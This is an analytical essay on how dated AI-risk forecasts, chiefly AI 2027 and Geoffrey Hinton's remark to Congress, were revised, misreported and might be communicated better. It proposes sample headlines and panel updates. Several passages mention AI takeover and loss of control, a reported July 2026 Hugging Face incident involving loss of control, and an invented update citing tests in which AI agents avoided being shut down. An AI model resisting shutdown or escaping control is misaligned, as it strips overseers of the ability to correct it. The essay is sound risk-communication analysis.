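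As other outlets picked up The Guardian's story, "AI might automate programming in 2027" became "AI will destroy humanity by 2027". In Croatia, Bug's headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, means that he predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 but has now changed his mind. tportal's headline, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, means "Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?" In Romania, Antena 3 used the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), although its article described 2027 as only a "most likely" estimate.

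The coverage also became more definite about who had taken the scenario seriously. Antena 3 reported that the US vice president, JD Vance, "seemed" to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview about the AI race with China. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported without qualification that he had referred to it.

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave the new model's dates to the month, but cautioned Japanese readers in one extra sentence that these were representative values from a probability model and did not mean that AGI would certainly arrive then.

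The authors are partly to blame for this reading because their title gives a year without a probability. They concede that they did not report their old medians or new modal year very prominently. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

### How the dates moved

The authors' median forecasts moved to later years during 2025. The table gives the year by which each author thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

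| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by three and a half. Some movement would have been normal even without new evidence, because a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of the event has to move the median a year later for every year in which the event doesn't happen. These medians moved several times faster than that, so both forecasters had also changed their minds about the pace of progress.

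AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best score rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario.

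At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The scenario's year of explosive progress would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The forecasters got 65% by averaging within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. Later in 2026, they put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. The later calculation left out some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% to 75% does not by itself show that AI had sped up. The forecasters were also grading their own predictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent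 institutions test influential forecasting models of this kind.

Other forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores for 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, argued that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much in response. How far a forecaster should move a date after a missed score depends on how closely they think benchmarks track real ability, and people disagree about that.

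By autumn 2026, forecast dates were moving earlier again. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate the whole process of AI research "any year now", and added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028." He presented the estimate as his own and gave both a probability and a deadline, whereas the title *AI 2027* gives only a year. He also kept the automation of research separate from any disaster that might follow. But he did not define how much of the research AI would have to do, so people may still argue in January 2029 about whether AI research was automated by the deadline.

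The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, it was unsettled whether they should allow for a deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow development, a late arrival will not count against the forecasts. Anyone who quotes the dates should therefore include this assumption.

### A revised forecast and a failed prediction

The authors named 2027 as the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, and a most likely year can easily have a probability well below 50%. In the invented example above it has 20%, so even a perfectly reliable forecaster would see that year end without superintelligence four times out of five. Such an outcome would refute the authors only if they had stated that superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

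Other parts of *AI 2027* can be proved wrong. The scenario forecast a benchmark score of 85% by mid-2025, with no probability attached, and the actual score was lower. Revising the later dates does not change that result. Publishing figures specific enough to be checked still deserves credit.

A forecaster who gives probabilities can still fail, either by being unreliable over many forecasts or by always revising in the same direction. A forecaster who expects to push a date back next year should already have done so. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, rose during 2025 and has since begun to fall again. His revisions have gone in both directions, but a change of more than 40 years in under five shows how uncertain each median was.

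People who check old statements often ignore this difference. *2025 in AI predictions* fairly marks as "False" a programmer's bet that a particular group would have AGI by the end of 2025. It gives the same mark to a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar "millennium" problems that year. That forecast left a 40% chance that this would not happen, so the outcome is only mild evidence against it.

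A dated forecast is hard to judge if it gives no clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will have clearly falsified Anthropic's forecast by the middle of 2027. It also discusses what probability Anthropic had in mind, since phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%. Without a stated probability, Anthropic and its critics can disagree in 2027 about how wrong the forecast was.

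Sceptics' forecasts can be vague too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) argues that *AI 2027* is far too aggressive and lists counter-predictions, the first of which is that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027. Some readers would say that the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has already proved this wrong, while others would say that nobody was hurt. A threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, would have settled the matter.

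### "Maybe a year"

A speaker can also give a deadline for action, which listeners easily mistake for the date of the disaster. At a closed briefing for members of Congress on 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was asked how long lawmakers had to act. He replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

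The remark's meaning changed in some international coverage. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, preserved it in a Greek headline about having perhaps a year left to set limits. In South Korea, the headline of SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) was that humanity would probably lose control within a year unless it built safeguards. In India, the summary of Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026) dropped the condition and stated that AI "could bypass human control within a year". In Turkey, NTV's *“Yapay zekanın babası” uyardı* (2026) first reported the remark correctly, but then attached "maybe a year" to a quotation about when superintelligence would arrive.

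Action against a danger has to start early enough to take effect before the danger arrives. Hinton told reporters that many researchers now expect superintelligence in a few years. If it were three years away, and a law took two years to pass and take effect, lawmakers would have one year left to start. That one-year deadline would not mean that anyone expected a disaster in a year. The National Hurricane Center also times its warnings to leave people enough time to prepare.

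Hinton's answer included neither a probability nor the time a law would need, so a quiet September 2027 will not show whether he was right. People may nevertheless treat it as a failed prediction. He could have reduced that risk by giving both dates, for example: "To have rules in force by 2029, Congress has to pass them by the end of 2027. I think there is a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2029." (These figures are invented.)

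Two senators who attended expressed urgency in different ways. According to SBS, Elizabeth Warren said that only the last few minutes remained to keep meaningful control of AI agents, which is vivid but impossible to check. John Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity would have to be taken seriously. His argument doesn't depend on a date. Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance justifies precautions if the possible loss is large enough, and a year without an incident does little to weaken that case.

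### Do dated warnings use up credibility?

Some people fear that if 2027 passes without a disaster, the public will dismiss later warnings. Headlines about an expert who "changed his mind", published almost two years before the end of 2027, suggest how this could happen. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic, had already called the scenario a work of fiction, according to Antena 3. 一色, who edits the Japanese site, at first found the scenario close to fortune-telling because it named a year. Lifland thinks it should perhaps have included more startling events, but accepts that each one gives critics more to attack.

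Others reply that forecasters cannot wait until they are certain. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote in November 2026 that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what happens next is. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, governments will have to prepare in far less time, which RAND's researchers treat as a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo told the senators that if more capable systems misbehaved in a year or two, people might not notice until it was too late.

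The second group has the better argument about preparation. A government that waits for agreement on the date may have no time left to write rules or train staff. But past failures matter more than thezvi allows. A member of Congress who can't assess the technical case has to rely partly on the speaker's record, and ignoring a long series of confident forecasts that proved wrong would be unreasonable.

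An accurate forecast can look wrong for years. If the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without one. A forecaster who announced each January that "this could be the year" would then probably seem to have been wrong five times. Saying "10% a year, so probably not this year" tells the public in advance that a year without a disaster is the more likely outcome.

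The cry-wolf studies can't establish how much credibility a forecaster would lose if 2027 passed without incident. Their results conflict, and they mostly concern tornado warnings, which people in some regions hear every year and can check against the weather outside. An AI forecast, by contrast, may come from someone the audience has never heard of and won't hear from again.

Thezvi advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and against plans that collapse if nothing decisive happens in 2027. The same advice would also work for public messages. A campaign with the slogan "one year left" fails the second test, because its organisers have to drop the slogan or explain it away in the second year.

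### Mobilising people and informing them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, object to talk of catastrophe for a different reason. They want to build public demand for AI regulation, and they argue that warnings of human extinction do not create it because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think *AI 2027*, for example, feels unrealistic to readers with no intuition for exponential growth. Lifland, by contrast, hoped that a story would feel more real than an abstract argument, and believes that it did for many readers. Neither side reports a test of the story against a plain argument, which could settle the disagreement.

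Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

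The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. It also records survey choices, not whether people signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. The abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

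According to SBS, the Hugging Face incident revived talks on AI rules among leaders of both parties in Congress. This fits the claim that people respond more to concrete events than to abstract dangers. But the incident concerned loss of control, which Trippenbach and colleagues had considered too remote from ordinary experience. Lawmakers are also not the general public, and the survey took place nine months before the incident.

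A message can mobilise people without informing them. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", and acknowledge that such stories lead people to overestimate how common these harms are. A campaigner may accept that, but a forecasting panel can't, because its job is to leave readers with roughly the right probability. Clear information may also not move people to act. In Savadori and colleagues' experiment, comparisons helped people distinguish small earthquake risks but did not change what they intended to do.

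The two aims therefore need different tests. A campaigner can count signatures, while a panel should ask readers what event the forecast describes, how likely it is and whether they expect it this year.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "Experts see a 5% chance of AI catastrophe". Several published estimates would fit this headline, though they differ in the event, deadline and conditions they cover. The table adds these missing details one step at a time. The headline and all the figures below are invented.

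| Step | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "AI causes at least 10,000 deaths worldwide within 12 months" | Reasonable practice. Surveys show that people fill in an unclear event for themselves |
| Period | "at some point from the start of 2027 to the end of 2046" | Experiments show that people misread time windows, but not that exact dates cure this |
| Whose estimate | "the median answer of 60 specialists surveyed in November 2026" | Reasonable practice |
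| Spread | "the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 15%" | Some experimental support for numerical ranges over a label such as "uncertain" |
| Strength of evidence | "no such disaster has happened, so the answers rest mainly on judgement" | A proposal that still needs testing on readers |
| This year | "for 2027 alone, the median answer was 0.1%" | Some experimental support for naming a nearer date, though it did not work for a one-year window |
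| Action | "the health ministry asks hospitals to rehearse a week without their networks" | Experimental support for giving advice along with a probability, from students in a road-salting task |
| Next update | "the panel will publish a new estimate in November 2027" | Reasonable practice |

The panel has to ask its members about 2027 separately, because the risk may not be the same every year. A 5% risk over 20 years, spread evenly, would be about 0.26% a year. The median answer for 2027 is lower, which suggests that the specialists expect the danger to grow. A journalist who divided 5% by 20 would get more than double the panel's figure for 2027.

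The new headline could be "Panel puts risk of AI disaster at 5% over 20 years". It is hardly longer than the old one, and it includes the period, which readers of the *AI 2027* coverage often found only in the article, if at all. The article could then begin:

> A panel of 60 specialists sees a 5% chance that AI will cause at least 10,000 deaths within a 12-month period between the start of 2027 and the end of 2046. The 5% is the median answer, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 15%. No such disaster has happened, so the panel relied mainly on judgement, and the true risk could be higher or lower. For 2027 alone, the median answer was 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. This is a long-term forecast, not a warning that a disaster is coming. The health ministry is asking every hospital to rehearse a week without its computer networks by June 2027, but it is not asking households to do anything.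 The panel will publish a new estimate in November 2027.

### Three later messages

If the panel publishes a new number, it should compare the new median with the old median, keep the same end date and explain what changed. Even if the yearly risk stayed constant, a 5% risk over 20 years would fall to about 4.8% after one year, because only 19 years would remain.

> The panel now puts the chance of an AI disaster by the end of 2046 at 8%, up from 5% a year ago. The definition, end date and survey questions are the same. Most members who raised their estimates pointed to new tests in which AI agents avoided being shut down. The median estimate for 2028 alone is 0.2%. The panel has not issued a warning, and the ministry's advice to hospitals has not changed.

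If the panel changes its definition or method, it should publish the figure on both the old and new basis for one year, so readers can tell how much of the change in the figure comes from the revision.

The second message comes after an incident. The panel usually has no basis for reassuring people or for saying that worse is coming. Officials will still be tempted to reassure, as they were in L'Aquila, and campaigners will be tempted to predict something worse.

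> On 3 March, AI agents disrupted hospital computers in two countries, and doctors have linked 12 deaths to the disruption. The panel's forecast is about events that kill at least 10,000 people. It did not predict this incident, and the panel does not know whether a larger one will follow. The national cyber agency is responding and will issue any warnings. Hospitals should follow its instructions now. The panel will review its long-term estimate by 3 April.

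This wording draws on the experience of earthquake agencies but has not itself been tested in an experiment. The sentence about the cyber agency matters most on the day of an incident, because readers in danger need instructions before they need a revised probability.

The third message is for the end of a quiet period. The panel should write it before publishing the original forecast, when no one can yet accuse the panel of making excuses.

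> Our 2026 forecast, which expired yesterday, gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a disaster of the kind we defined. AI caused no such disaster. This does not prove that our figure was right, because someone who had said 1% or 15% would also have expected no disaster. We gave about a 5% chance to each of 80 other events, so we would have expected about four to happen, and three did. Our current forecast runs to the end of 2066.

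The comparison with 80 other forecasts helps readers decide whether to trust the next one, but a panel can include this comparison only if it has also been forecasting smaller and more frequent events. *AI 2027* could be updated well before 31 December 2027 with a statement of this kind, giving the probability now assigned to each milestone by that date. Readers could then compare those probabilities with what happened.
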